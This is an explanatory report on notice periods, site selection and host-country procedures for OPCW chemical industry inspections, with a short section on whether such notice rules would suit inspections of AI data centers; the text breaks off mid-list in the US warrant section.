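# Notice periods and point-of-entry procedures for chemical industry inspections, and whether the same notice would work for AI data centers

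## Chemical industry inspections and the parties to them

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), an arms control treaty in force since 29 April 1997, has 193 member states. It forbids them to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires any that own such weapons to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, administers the treaty. Its inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles by July 2023 (OPCW, 2025). They also carry out about 200 inspections a year at ordinary chemical plants, most of them commercial. For a commercial plant, the OPCW notifies the government concerned at least 48 or 120 hours before the inspectors reach the site, depending on what the plant makes.

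### Why commercial plants come under inspection

Whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its purpose. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) restates the rule that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm others through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. The statement came after five European governments concluded that the Russian politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin first found in a frog. States keep the right to make and use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine. Because the same substance can be lawful or a breach of the Convention depending on its purpose, a list of banned substances would not be enough. The Convention instead requires states to declare what their industry does and lets inspectors check the declarations.

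Three lists, called schedules, sort the chemicals roughly by how much commercial use they have. Schedule 1 holds chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. Schedule 2 holds toxic chemicals and precursors (ingredients for making others) with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 holds former weapons agents and precursors that industry uses in bulk. A fourth category covers plants whose products are on none of the lists. The OPCW calls these plants other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), and the treaty calls their products discrete organic chemicals. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Inspection Information for Producers and Users of Chemicals* explains that these plants matter because the same vessels and pipes could make toxic chemicals or their precursors. The plants of most interest are multi-purpose ones with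 batch reactors, which operators can empty and refill with something else.

Every year companies report to their government, and the government reports to the OPCW. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* says that figures for the past year are due within 90 days of its end, and forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the new year begins. A declared site can be inspected only if it exceeds a certain quantity of a chemical. The thresholds below appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, written for American companies, and in its British equivalent, UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

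| Category | Yearly quantity above which a site is open to inspection | Maximum length of an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 10 kilograms of BZ, 1 tonne of PFIB or amiton, or 10 tonnes of any chemical in part B of the schedule (produced, processed or consumed) | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes (produced) | 24 hours |
| OCPF | 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total (produced by synthesis) | 24 hours |

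The qualifying periods also differ. A Schedule 2 site qualifies if it passed the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to do so in the next one, so it cannot leave the regime by stopping production for a season. Schedule 3 sites are judged on the previous year or the coming one, and OCPFs on the previous year alone. The Schedule 2 threshold excludes about half of the declarable facilities, while the OCPF threshold excludes few. At the end of 2024, 229 of 457 declarable Schedule 2 facilities were large enough for inspection, compared with 4,441 of 4,617 OCPFs.

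Inspections of Schedule 1 facilities have no fixed time limit. There were 28 of these facilities worldwide at the end of 2024. Australia has one, which belongs to its defence research organisation.

### What the inspectors verify, and for how long

At every commercial plant, inspectors check that activities on the site match the declaration and look for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals, especially their production. At Schedule 2 sites, they must also satisfy themselves that nobody has diverted the declared chemicals to a forbidden use, an aim known as non-diversion.

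To verify non-diversion, inspectors need a material balance. They compare the total amount of the chemical that the site made, bought and imported with the total it consumed, sold, shipped out and lost. If the totals differ, some of the chemical is missing or the records are wrong. At a Schedule 2 site, the balance covers the three previous calendar years and the current year up to the day of the visit. For OCPFs, inspectors only need to confirm that production fell within the declared range, usually from monthly records for the previous year and daily records for a few chosen months. National guides differ somewhat on Schedule 3. UKNA tells companies to expect a material balance, while the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office describes the same lighter check as for OCPFs.

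The 96 and 24 hours in the table cover only inspection activity, not the company's opening briefing, which can last up to three hours. The inspectors then have up to 24 more hours to write their preliminary report. The inspectors normally keep to the plant's working day, although they could in principle work around the clock. As a result, a 24-hour inspection in Australia takes two or three working days on site, and a Schedule 2 inspection takes four or five. Both sides can agree to an extension.

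Most findings are minor. In 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. In 11, they recorded an "issue requiring further attention", which covers more serious errors such as an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure. They recorded no "uncertainty", the most serious finding, which they use when missing records or refused access prevent them from confirming that chemicals had not been diverted or that there was no Schedule 1 production. Three OCPF inspections were at sites that were not subject to inspection, because the declarations were wrong.

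That is a good record for declared sites, the only sites that routine inspections cover. For suspected undeclared sites, the Convention provides for challenge inspections, which any member state can request at any location in another member state. No state had ever requested one when UKNA wrote its guide, and the OPCW received no request in 2024.

### Who answers to whom

The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, under the Director-General. It chooses the sites, notifies the governments and employs the inspectors full-time. An inspection team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it plans to take and analyse samples. The Director-General signs the team's inspection mandate, the instructions that set the aims of the visit. The team leader reports to superiors in The Hague. The Secretariat answers to the member states, which meet in a yearly Conference and a smaller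 Executive Council.

Each member state names a government office, called the national authority, to deal with the OPCW and with its own industry. Britain's is in the energy department and Australia's is in the foreign ministry. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority and sends the company its written notice, while the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, leads the officials who accompany the inspectors at most industrial sites. Americans call this group the host team, and most other countries call it the escort team. A British escort team usually consists of two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down.

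The escort team must ensure that the inspectors get everything the treaty entitles them to, while also holding them to their mandate and protecting the company's trade secrets. If inspectors ask an American plant for access that the company thinks excessive, the leader of the host team decides whether the request is reasonable and within the scope of the inspection.

The Convention binds states, so a plant operator's duty to admit inspectors comes from national law and is owed to its own government. According to *Verification*, a page by India's national authority, NACWC, anyone in India who refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection commits an offence. British prosecutors can act against a company that fails to keep adequate records or give sufficient access. An American company may decline to consent, in which case the host team applies for an administrative warrant. How well this arrangement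 works depends on the national law, and by the end of 2024, 29 of the 193 member states had yet to report any such legislation to the OPCW.

Inspectors, however, treat the company and the government as one party. The Australian guide describes the national authority and the facility together as the "Inspected State Party", and an uncertainty at one badly run plant gives every other member reason to suspect that the whole country is in breach. The national authority therefore has its own reasons to want the plant well prepared.

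### How the Secretariat chooses a site

A Schedule 2 site can roughly predict when it will be inspected. Its first inspection comes within a year of its initial declaration, and the timing of later ones depends on the risk inspectors found there. In Britain, the interval has been three to four years. Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs are selected by random draw.

The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the draw for OCPFs in detail. The Secretariat first gives each site a relevance score, built from five factors:

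- the number of plants on the site that make discrete organic chemicals;
- the volume of production, where a site making 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year weighs three times as much as a smaller or a larger one;
- the presence of a plant making compounds of phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many warfare agents (a weight of 7, against 1 without such a plant);
- the type of product, with a weight of 1, 3 or 7;
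- the time since the last inspection, which counts as 1 if there was none in the past ten years and otherwise as the number of years divided by ten.

It then sorts each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score and merges the thirds into three worldwide pools. It sets aside some inspections for repeat visits (5% of the total from 2005 to 2011) and takes 85% of the rest from the top pool, 10% from the middle and 5% from the bottom. The inspections from the bottom pool are meant as a deterrent, since even the operator of a plant with a very low score cannot rule out a visit.

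Within a pool the draw is random but weighted. A country with *n* sites in the pool gets 1 + √*n*/2 geographical points and 1 + √*S*/2 technical points, where *S* is the sum of its sites' scores. Its share of each type of point is its own total divided by the total for all countries. The Secretariat splits the geographical share equally among the country's sites and the technical share in proportion to their scores. A site's chance in a single draw is the average of the two results. The square roots favour sites in countries with fewer sites. A country with 100 sites in the pool gets 6 geographical points and a country with 4 sites gets 2, so in the geographical half of the calculation each site in the second country has more than eight times the chance of a site in the first.

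No plant site may receive more than two inspections a year. A country also may not receive more than 20 inspections a year of its Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs combined, or three plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, whichever is lower.

This selection creates an operator's uncertainty about whether and when inspectors will come, and the notice ends it days before they arrive. Some operators face less uncertainty than others. A site that has just been inspected moves into the pool for repeat visits with a recency factor close to zero, so its manager can reasonably expect some years without another inspection. The Secretariat has since extended this relief to mixed plant sites, which fall under more than one category. In its random selection for 2024, an earlier inspection under one category also counted for the others.

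### How many inspections take place

The Secretariat carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, in 39 countries, the same number as the year before.

| Category | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Share inspected in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
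| OCPF | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 130 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 200 |

At the 2024 pace, visiting every OCPF once would take about 32 years. The Secretariat worked a little faster from 2015 to 2019, when it made 241 inspections a year, but it made only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, though the Director-General warned in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might keep it from completing the 2026 plan.

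India, which has a large chemical industry, had received 383 industry inspections by 18 June 2024: 15 at Schedule 1 facilities, 100 at Schedule 2 sites, 51 at Schedule 3 sites and 217 at OCPFs. The OCPF inspections began only in 2003 but now make up more than half of the total. In both 2014 and 2017, India's Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections together reached the ceiling of 20. China received its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament.

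### Why AI proposals look to inspection regimes

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of specialised chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. In a training run, many chips compute together for weeks or months to produce an AI model, and the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state from which it can resume. In inference, the chips run a finished model to answer requests. Much of the same hardware can do both. As with a batch reactor, the equipment is lawful and useful, and the concern is how it is being used. Proposals for international agreements on AI often involve limits on the largest training runs, and states would want to check that companies in rival countries were keeping to them. The CWC is one of the few treaties under which international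 inspectors already routinely enter private companies, with thresholds, escorts and rules for trade secrets that took years to negotiate. This makes it a natural model for an AI agreement, which would also adopt its notice period unless negotiators chose a different one.

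## How many hours of notice each kind of plant gets

The Convention sets a minimum notice period for each kind of inspection, from 12 hours for a challenge inspection to 120 hours for a site that makes Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals. The rules are in the verification annex of the treaty's official text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Part II of the annex requires the Director-General to notify the state and identify the site before the inspectors reach the point of entry, an airport or other place that the state has named in advance. Other parts set the number of hours for each category and override Part II where they differ.

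| Inspection | Minimum notice | The count ends when inspectors reach | Paragraph in the verification annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, initial | 72 hours | the point of entry | Part III, 18 |
| Schedule 1, routine | 24 hours | the point of entry | Part III, 17 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | the plant site | Part VII, 30 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | the plant site | Part VIII, 25 |
| OCPF | 120 hours | the plant site | Part IX, 21 |
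| Challenge | 12 hours | the point of entry | Part X, 6 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the same periods and the same end points in its regulations for American companies.

Every notice period starts when the OPCW notifies the government, which must acknowledge the notification within an hour. The company learns of the inspection only when its national authority passes the message on, so the company always has somewhat less time than the table shows.

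Notice under the treaty runs in consecutive hours, including nights, weekends and holidays. If inspectors are due at an OCPF at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the Secretariat can wait until 9 a.m. on the previous Wednesday to notify the state. The plant then has three working days to prepare. For a Schedule 2 site with the same appointment, the deadline is 9 a.m. on Saturday, so an office that closes at weekends would have no working days to prepare.

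Challenge inspections have the shortest notice, and the suspected country may learn which site is at issue only 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), a late draft of the treaty dated 10 August, already had this 12-hour rule. The state requesting the inspection first names the suspected country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the reason for its concern. It can supply the location later, provided that the Director-General still has time to pass it on by the deadline. After they arrive, the inspectors can monitor the site's exits.

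### Why the end point of the count matters

A national authority has up to 12 hours to get the inspectors from the point of entry to the site. This journey is part of the notice period if the period ends when they reach the plant gate, but it gives the plant extra time if the period ends when they reach the point of entry.

For a routine Schedule 1 inspection, the state gets at least 24 hours' notice before the inspectors land. A plant a 2-hour drive from the airport would therefore have at least 26 hours before they reach the gate, and a plant 12 hours away would have at least 36. For a Schedule 2 inspection, both plants would have 48 hours, because the notice period runs until the team reaches the plant. The team could land at hour 46 for the nearer plant and at hour 36 for the remote one. The remote plant would thus get 12 more hours for a Schedule 2 inspection than for a Schedule 1 inspection,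 rather than the 24-hour difference between the two official notice periods.

Counting to the gate gives every operator the same minimum notice, wherever the plant is. But the Secretariat must estimate the length of the journey when it plans the flight. If it allows 12 hours and the drive takes only 4, the inspectors will reach the gate of a Schedule 2 site at hour 40 and have to wait until hour 48. Counting to the point of entry avoids this problem, because the Secretariat knows when its team will land. However, the state's officials arrange the transport, so the state controls the last part of the operator's preparation time. A slow journey gives the plant more time, up to the 12-hour limit.

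National guides do not always make clear when the notice period ends. Singapore Customs' *Inspections*, a page for companies, lists periods of 24, 48 and 120 hours without specifying their end point. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's timeline seems to count all three to the meeting at the airport, followed by up to 12 hours of travel. On that reading, a Schedule 2 site would have up to 60 hours and an OCPF up to 132. The treaty guarantees only 48 and 120 hours before the inspectors reach the gate, and its text prevails over a national guide. For a Schedule 2 site, the 12-hour difference is a quarter of the guaranteed notice.

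### From the notification to the start of the inspection

The timelines below assume that the Secretariat gives the minimum notice and that the journey from the airport takes the full 12 hours. Hour 0 is when the government receives the notification.

| Event | Schedule 2 site | OCPF |
|---|---|---|
| The government receives the notification | hour 0 | hour 0 |
| Deadline for acknowledging it | hour 1 | hour 1 |
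| The inspectors land | hour 36 | hour 108 |
| The inspectors reach the plant gate | hour 48 | hour 120 |
| The company's briefing ends and the inspection starts, at the latest | hour 51 | hour 123 |

A Schedule 3 site has the same timeline as an OCPF.

The landing time in the table is the earliest that makes sense for a plant 12 hours away. With a shorter journey, the team would land later and reach the gate at the same hour. When the inspection starts depends partly on the company, because its staff give the briefing, which can take up to three hours. If they use all three, the first inspection activity begins 51 hours after the company's government is notified, rather than 48.

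The OCPF has two and a half times as long to prepare as the Schedule 2 site, but its inspection is only a quarter as long. If the inspectors worked around the clock, they would use up their 96 hours at the Schedule 2 site and their 24 hours at the OCPF by the same point, hour 147. In practice, inspectors keep to the plant's working day, so both inspections end later. The treaty allows roughly the same total time for each plant, but most of it is for inspection at the Schedule 2 site and for preparation at the OCPF.

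### The minimum and actual practice

The treaty sets these periods as minimums, so the Secretariat can give more notice. The Australian office tells companies that it receives "approximately five days' notice" of an inspection, without distinguishing between categories, although its timeline shows a separate minimum for each.

The guide may describe the most common case, since Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, for which the minimum notice is five days, accounted for 147 of the 200 industry inspections worldwide in 2024. Or the Secretariat may give Australia five days even for Schedule 2 sites, although the distance does not make this necessary. The journey from The Hague to Australia takes about a day, which would fit into a 48-hour notice period even with a 12-hour transfer at the end. Both explanations are plausible, so the guide is weak evidence that Schedule 2 sites normally get more than 48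 hours.

Longer notice weakens verification because the operator learns the inspection date sooner. If a company plans a new activity with Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals after the annual declaration, its government must declare the activity at least five days before it begins. With a week's notice of an inspection, a state could also respond by declaring a new activity and lawfully starting it before the inspectors arrive. The minimum notice periods don't allow this, because none is longer than five days.

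### Inspections with sampling

Part VII of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, requires inspectors at Schedule 2 sites to take and analyse samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. Sampling is optional at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. None of these rules sets a separate notice period for sampling, and the minimum for a Schedule 2 inspection is 48 hours regardless of what equipment the team brings.

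Longer notice makes practical sense for an inspection with sampling, because the team may be twice as large and needs analytical instruments that may have to travel as freight. The escort manual from India's national authority, NACWC, says the notification lists all approved equipment, whether the inspectors carry it or send it as cargo. The state can therefore tell from the notification whether to expect an analysis. The plant also has more to prepare. The Australian checklist advises companies to calibrate their own analytical equipment for such an inspection and to have trained operators available.

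The Secretariat can take account of all this by notifying the state earlier than it must. A plant could not insist on the longer notice, since giving it would be the Secretariat's choice.

### Two sites on one trip

The Secretariat sometimes combines two inspections, in one country or two, into a single trip by the same team. These sequential inspections are common enough that the OPCW (2015), in its template for reports on OCPF inspections, tells teams to indicate whether an inspection was sequential. The rules for the three commercial categories do not mention sequential inspections, so each site keeps its own minimum notice period, counted to the team's arrival at that site.

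The second plant may get more than the minimum notice. Suppose that a team reaches an OCPF at hour 120, spends three working days there, travels for a day and arrives at the second plant at hour 216. If the Secretariat notifies the government of both inspections at hour 0, the second plant has 216 hours, or nine days, to prepare. To give the second plant only the minimum notice, the Secretariat would have to send a separate notification later. If the second plant is also an OCPF, the Secretariat would have to send it by hour 96, a day before the team reaches the first plant.

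The timing is more complicated when the second stop is a Schedule 2 site. The 48-hour rule alone would let the Secretariat wait until hour 168, when the inspectors are beginning their third day at the first plant. This works if the second site is in another country, because the team has yet to land there. If both sites are in the same country, the team has already passed through the point of entry, and Part II requires notification before that. Read literally, this means the Secretariat must send the second notification before the landing at hour 108, so the second site would have at least 108 hours. The same plant could thus get more than twice as much notice when the first inspection is in its own country as when it is abroad. This is an inference from rules written for single inspections, and the Secretariat and a state could agree on another reading.

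Australia accepts sequential inspections, and its national authority tells the plant concerned when a second inspection is planned, in Australia or elsewhere. The authority protects the identity of both sites, so the first operator should not be able to warn the second. The authority will still know both names if both sites are in Australia.

### Why riskier chemicals got shorter notice

The treaty's negotiators met in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva. Their draft of 22 June 1992 sets 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 sites and 120 for Schedule 3 sites. The August draft keeps both periods and sets 120 hours for OCPFs. The drafts don't explain the choice of these periods, so any explanation has to be inferred from how they fit with the other rules.

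Negotiators probably graded the whole regime by risk, including notice. Schedule 2 chemicals are closer to weapons than Schedule 3 chemicals, and inspectors have stronger powers at Schedule 2 plants in almost every respect.

| Rule | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 and OCPF |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Access to records | The state must provide it, as appropriate | The inspectors have it if they and the state agree that it will help |
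| Sampling | Required | Optional |
| Parts of the site beyond the declared plants | The state must grant access, under agreed rules | The inspectors and the state agree on the extent of access |
| Written agreement on how to inspect the site | Standard, unless both sides consider it unnecessary | Only if the state asks for one |

Shorter notice fits this pattern. The more an inspection is meant to detect, the less time the plant has to get ready for it.

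Risk cannot be the only consideration, though, because a Schedule 1 facility gets 72 hours before its first inspection and 24 before later ones, when its chemicals are just as dangerous. By then the staff have been through an inspection, the inspectors know the layout, and the two sides have at least begun to settle the procedures. Familiarity could also explain part of the difference between the commercial categories. Inspectors return to Schedule 2 sites every few years, usually under a written agreement, while the manager of an OCPF may never have met an inspector. An operator who has to find records, prepare a briefing and learn the rules for the first time needs longer than one who has done it before.

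This second explanation also doesn't account for Schedule 2 sites, which get 48 hours even before their first inspection, when they are as inexperienced as any OCPF. If negotiators had cared mainly about readiness, they could have given these sites longer notice for the first inspection, as they did for Schedule 1. They probably gave more weight to risk when setting notice for the commercial categories and to familiarity when setting it for Schedule 1.

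The June draft also departs from a simple scale of risk in its treatment of former chemical weapons factories. It requires 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach the facility for a regular inspection, the same as for a commercial Schedule 2 plant, even though these factories were the most sensitive sites of all. One likely reason is that inspectors did not depend on surprise there. Under the draft, they place seals and other devices in the factories to reveal any restart of production or removal of equipment between visits, so a somewhat longer notice period carries less risk. They can also inspect up to four times a year, and the Director-General can shorten the 48 hours if there is an urgent problem.

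The record of the negotiations gives only indirect evidence of what governments and industry wanted. Governments tried out inspections before they agreed on the rules. In early 1991, the Conference on Disarmament received a report by Canada and the Netherlands on a trial challenge inspection, and a paper by Sweden on how verification of the chemical industry would fit into the treaty's general system. In February 1992, according to a later list by the Conference, Australia submitted a paper on a trial inspection at a Schedule 3 or similar facility. These trials would have given negotiators some idea of how long a plant needs to prepare, although it is unclear from the titles whether the papers discussed notice.

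The provisions on OCPFs suggest that governments were most cautious about this category. The August draft postpones OCPF inspections until the fourth year after the treaty's entry into force, has the Director-General first report on experience with the other categories, and provides for a later review of the OCPF rules. A long notice period fits this caution. So does the general rule, kept in the final treaty, that inspectors must cause the state "the least possible inconvenience". Companies that make ordinary organic chemicals, which own most of the sites now open to inspection, had the most to gain from the long notice and the inconvenience rule.

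Notice depends on which chemicals a site declares, not on how quickly its equipment could be converted to another use. A multi-purpose plant with batch reactors, the kind that interests inspectors most, gets 120 hours if it makes only unlisted chemicals. A plant that makes only a single Schedule 2 chemical gets 48 hours, even though its equipment may be much harder to convert.

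## What the national authority does once the notification arrives

The Secretariat can send a notification at any hour, and the receiving state has one hour to acknowledge it. Its national authority therefore needs someone who can read and answer the message at night, at weekends and on public holidays. This duty officer gets more practice in some countries than in others. India received 22 inspections in 2023, and Britain receives about ten in an average year. Australia had received only 72 between the treaty's entry into force and the end of June 2024, or fewer than three a year, according to *Status of CWC implementation in Australia*, a page by the country's safeguards office, ASNO.

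### What the notification contains

The treaty's general rules on inspections, in Part II of its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, require seven items in a notification (paragraph 32):

- the type of inspection;
- the point of entry;
- the date and estimated time of arrival there;
- the means of arrival;
- the site to be inspected;
- the names of the inspectors and inspection assistants;
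- clearance for the aircraft, if the team is coming on a special flight.

The Secretariat identifies the site by the name or code in the state's own declarations, so the duty officer has to look up the plant and its contact person. The notification gives the team's arrival time at the airport. To tell the plant when to expect the team, the officer has to add the time needed for the airport checks and the drive.

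A state can negotiate very little in the notification. It may object to an individual inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and once the notification arrives, the state may not try to remove anyone named in it. It also cannot delay the team over visas, because it must already have issued each inspector a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years. A change to the points of entry also takes 30 days. The longest notice period is five days, so a state cannot use either 30-day process to stop an inspection it has just learned about.

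The duty officer has one more deadline if the inspectors come on a special flight. The Secretariat may charter a plane for a challenge inspection, or for any inspection where scheduled flights would not get the inspectors there in time. It must send the flight plan at least six hours before the plane leaves its last airfield outside the country, and the state must approve the plan at least three hours before departure. So the officer may have only three hours to get the approval.

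### Telling the plant

*Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for escort officers published by India's National Authority CWC, includes an OPCW list of tasks for a state about to receive an inspection. After acknowledging the notification, the state's national authority contacts the other agencies it will need and informs the plant. It should use this first contact to remind the plant that it must provide records, access and a room for the inspectors to work in.

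In Britain, UKNA telephones the company's representative, usually the person who submits its declarations, "the moment it receives notification", and then confirms the details in writing. Practice elsewhere is similar, judging by guidance from Australia and India and by Singapore Customs' *OPCW Inspection Process*.

The United States has the most formal procedure. Under *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the current regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), two departments notify the plant separately. The State Department sends written notice to the owner and to the operator or other person in charge of the premises. It must do so within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, "or as soon as possible thereafter". BIS, for the Commerce Department, writes to the plant's inspection contact to ask whether the company consents and whether it wants help preparing.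 The departments have divided the work this way since the *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), which BIS issued under its former name, the Bureau of Export Administration.

| Country | When the plant hears | What the plant learns |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | At once by telephone, then in writing | Arrival date and time, names of inspectors and escorts, focus of the inspection, what the site must provide, transport, special needs such as diets |
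| United States | Within six hours in writing from the State Department; as soon as possible from BIS | Type of inspection, basis for choosing the site, start and period of the inspection, names and titles of inspectors |
| Australia | Immediately | Names and nationalities of inspectors, names of escorts, expected arrival time |
| India | After the authority has acknowledged the notification, which it does within an hour | Date, arrival time, details of inspectors and escorts |
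| Singapore | Immediately | Purpose, expected period, number of inspectors and officials |

The operator therefore learns of the inspection almost as soon as the government does. Even if the State Department uses all six hours, an American Schedule 2 site loses only an eighth of its 48 hours of notice, and an OCPF loses a twentieth of its 120.

The treaty's notification rules require the Director-General to notify the state but set no deadline for the state to tell the plant. A government could therefore keep the name of the site to itself for a day or two while it booked cars and appointed escorts, and one that suspected a company of cheating would have good reason to do so. None of the five countries describes such a practice, and officials have a strong incentive to call the plant early, since an unprepared plant reflects badly on the country.

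### Escorts, border officials and hotel rooms

The state may send its own representatives with the inspectors, as long as this does not delay the inspectors. Australia usually sends two officials, and Britain adds a technical adviser. India's implementing act requires an enforcement officer to accompany every team.

U.S. law is more specific about who accompanies the inspectors. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the part of federal law that implements the Convention, requires an FBI special agent on every visit, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Congress probably wanted to assure companies that a treaty inspection would not become a check on their emissions or workplace safety. Unless the Convention requires access, inspectors also may not see data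 on finances, pricing, personnel, research, or environmental and safety compliance.

The duty officer next alerts customs and immigration, so that the staff on shift know the inspectors have diplomatic privileges and can let them through quickly. The duty officer also needs a room at the airport where the two sides can check documents and equipment. Britain also contacts the police and its travel provider.

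The state then provides or arranges transport, lodging, meals, interpreters, communications, working space and medical care, and the OPCW repays the costs. Britain asks the company to provide lunch because inspectors who stay on the site finish sooner.

Sampling makes the arrangements harder. In Britain, officials contact the OPCW as soon as they learn that the team will take samples, and have the analytical equipment sent straight to the plant. The inspectors need about 20 square metres of laboratory space on or near the site, with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. If the plant has no suitable laboratory, the authority has to find one elsewhere before the team arrives.

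### Visiting the plant before the inspectors do

All five authorities offer to visit the plant in advance, but at different points. In India, some of the escort officers travel ahead and help the company prepare its opening briefing. Australian and Singaporean officials visit to finalise the arrangements and explain the process. Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* describes the visit as help for the operator.

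An American company can ask for a free advance team to help with the briefing, the records, the plant tour and the inspection plan. According to BIS, the team generally reaches the area one to two days after the OPCW's notification. That leaves three or four days before the inspectors arrive at an OCPF. At a Schedule 2 site, where the inspection is more demanding but the minimum notice is 48 hours, it leaves a day at most, and the team could arrive at about the same time as the inspectors.

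Britain avoids this problem by visiting some plants before an inspection is announced. UKNA visits every newly declared Schedule 2 site above the declaration threshold and every newly declared Schedule 3 site above the inspection threshold. During the visit, it explains the declarations, the inspection process and the company's legal duties. OCPFs can ask for the same visit after a notification, which leaves five days to arrange it. Australia also does some of the work early. According to ASNO's *The inspection process*, the office's inspectors check compliance with Australian law and help plants prepare for a possible OPCW inspection.

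### What the plant needs the time for

The inspectors arrive knowing little about the plant, because a declaration gives quantities or ranges but almost no information about the layout or the processes. The company has to explain these in its opening briefing, for which UKNA estimates an hour is usually enough. American rules require the briefing to cover, among other things, safety alarms, the boundaries of the declared area, a simplified flow diagram and any scheduled chemicals on the site, whether declared or not.

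The company also has to find people who can answer questions, and UKNA recommends plant and laboratory managers who know their areas. Someone must have the keys, since inspectors may ask to see locked buildings and production lines that closed years ago. The inspectors also need a lockable room for their computers and papers, and they seal the room whenever they leave.

Records probably take the most work. For a Schedule 2 inspection, a British company should have its production, processing and consumption figures ready, along with the supporting invoices, import and export records, raw material purchases, dispatch records and waste records. UKNA suggests using a rental agreement, a council tax bill or a telephone bill to prove who owns the site and where it is.

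Inspectors bring their own hard hats, goggles and safety shoes, but the plant has to supply any special protective equipment and arrange a site induction. If an area requires particular clothing or training, the company should tell the national authority before the inspectors land.

Finally, companies use the time to protect trade secrets unrelated to the Convention. They may remove unrelated papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive area. The Bureau of Industry and Security also suggests planning a route that avoids such areas or does not draw attention to them. American companies have to identify their own secrets, because officials treat information as confidential only if the company has told them it is. Officials generally help with these measures, but UKNA warns companies to use them sparingly, since routine use would make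 inspectors suspicious. The measures are lawful as long as the company can still show compliance, although a company with something to hide could take the same steps.

A company can do much of this before any notification arrives. It can write the briefing, identify its trade secrets, name a liaison officer and check its declaration months ahead, and UKNA encourages all declared plants to do so. A well-prepared plant then only has to find out who is at work that week, update its records and settle practical details with the escorts. The long notice therefore mainly helps companies that have never prepared, and an OCPF probably does not need the full 120 hours, at least after its first inspection.

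### What goes wrong

The person who knows the plant may be away. Inspectors can change the order of their visit if a manager is free only on certain days, but this helps little when the whole inspection lasts 24 hours. It is better to have a deputy who knows the process and can open the doors. The risk of an absence is greatest at Schedule 2 sites, where the entire notice period can fall on a weekend.

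The plant may also be idle, and the general rules do not require the company to start it up. Inspectors may not operate equipment themselves. If they want to see a particular operation, they have to ask the company's representative, who must arrange it as far as possible. The inspection can still go ahead if the plant is idle, because the inspectors can examine the equipment and the records of past production. UKNA advises Schedule 2 companies to have downtime and maintenance records ready, which would help explain why nothing is running.

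A plant may be inspected even after its production has fallen below the threshold. An American OCPF that expects to make 200 tonnes or less in the current year can report this to BIS by 15 December. If an eligible plant misses that date, it stays open to inspection for at least the first 90 days of the next year.

Outdated declarations are a more common problem. Typical errors are in the site's name, owner or address, the number of plants, and the product type codes. Some cause trouble before the inspectors land, because the authority uses the declaration to find the plant and may call someone who has left the company. If American officials cannot deliver the written notice, they may post it prominently at the site.

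Errors in the declared production figures come out during the records review, if not before. The company can check the figures against its records as soon as it hears of the inspection and present any corrections at the briefing. The inspectors may still record the error, but they will not have to work out what happened.

An American plant owner who never received the previous owner's records must tell BIS when they learn of the inspection. BIS can then contact the previous owner, who must by law provide them. With 48 hours' notice, getting the records in time could be difficult if they are in storage or the previous owner is slow to reply.

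### When an American company refuses consent

The U.S. Code allows an American owner or operator to withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". Under BIS's regulation, the company has four hours from receiving the notice to consent. If it does not consent in that time, BIS applies to a federal judge for an administrative warrant, normally in a proceeding where only the government appears.

The government does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if a sworn statement establishes that:

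- the Convention is in force for the United States;
- the site has to report data and is subject to routine inspection;
- the purpose is the one that the law sets for that category of plant;
- the government has specified the areas, documents and other items to be searched or seized;
- the inspection stays within the yearly limits for the site and, where one applies, for the country;
- the Secretariat followed the treaty's procedures in choosing the site;
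- the inspection has an earliest starting time and a latest finishing time;
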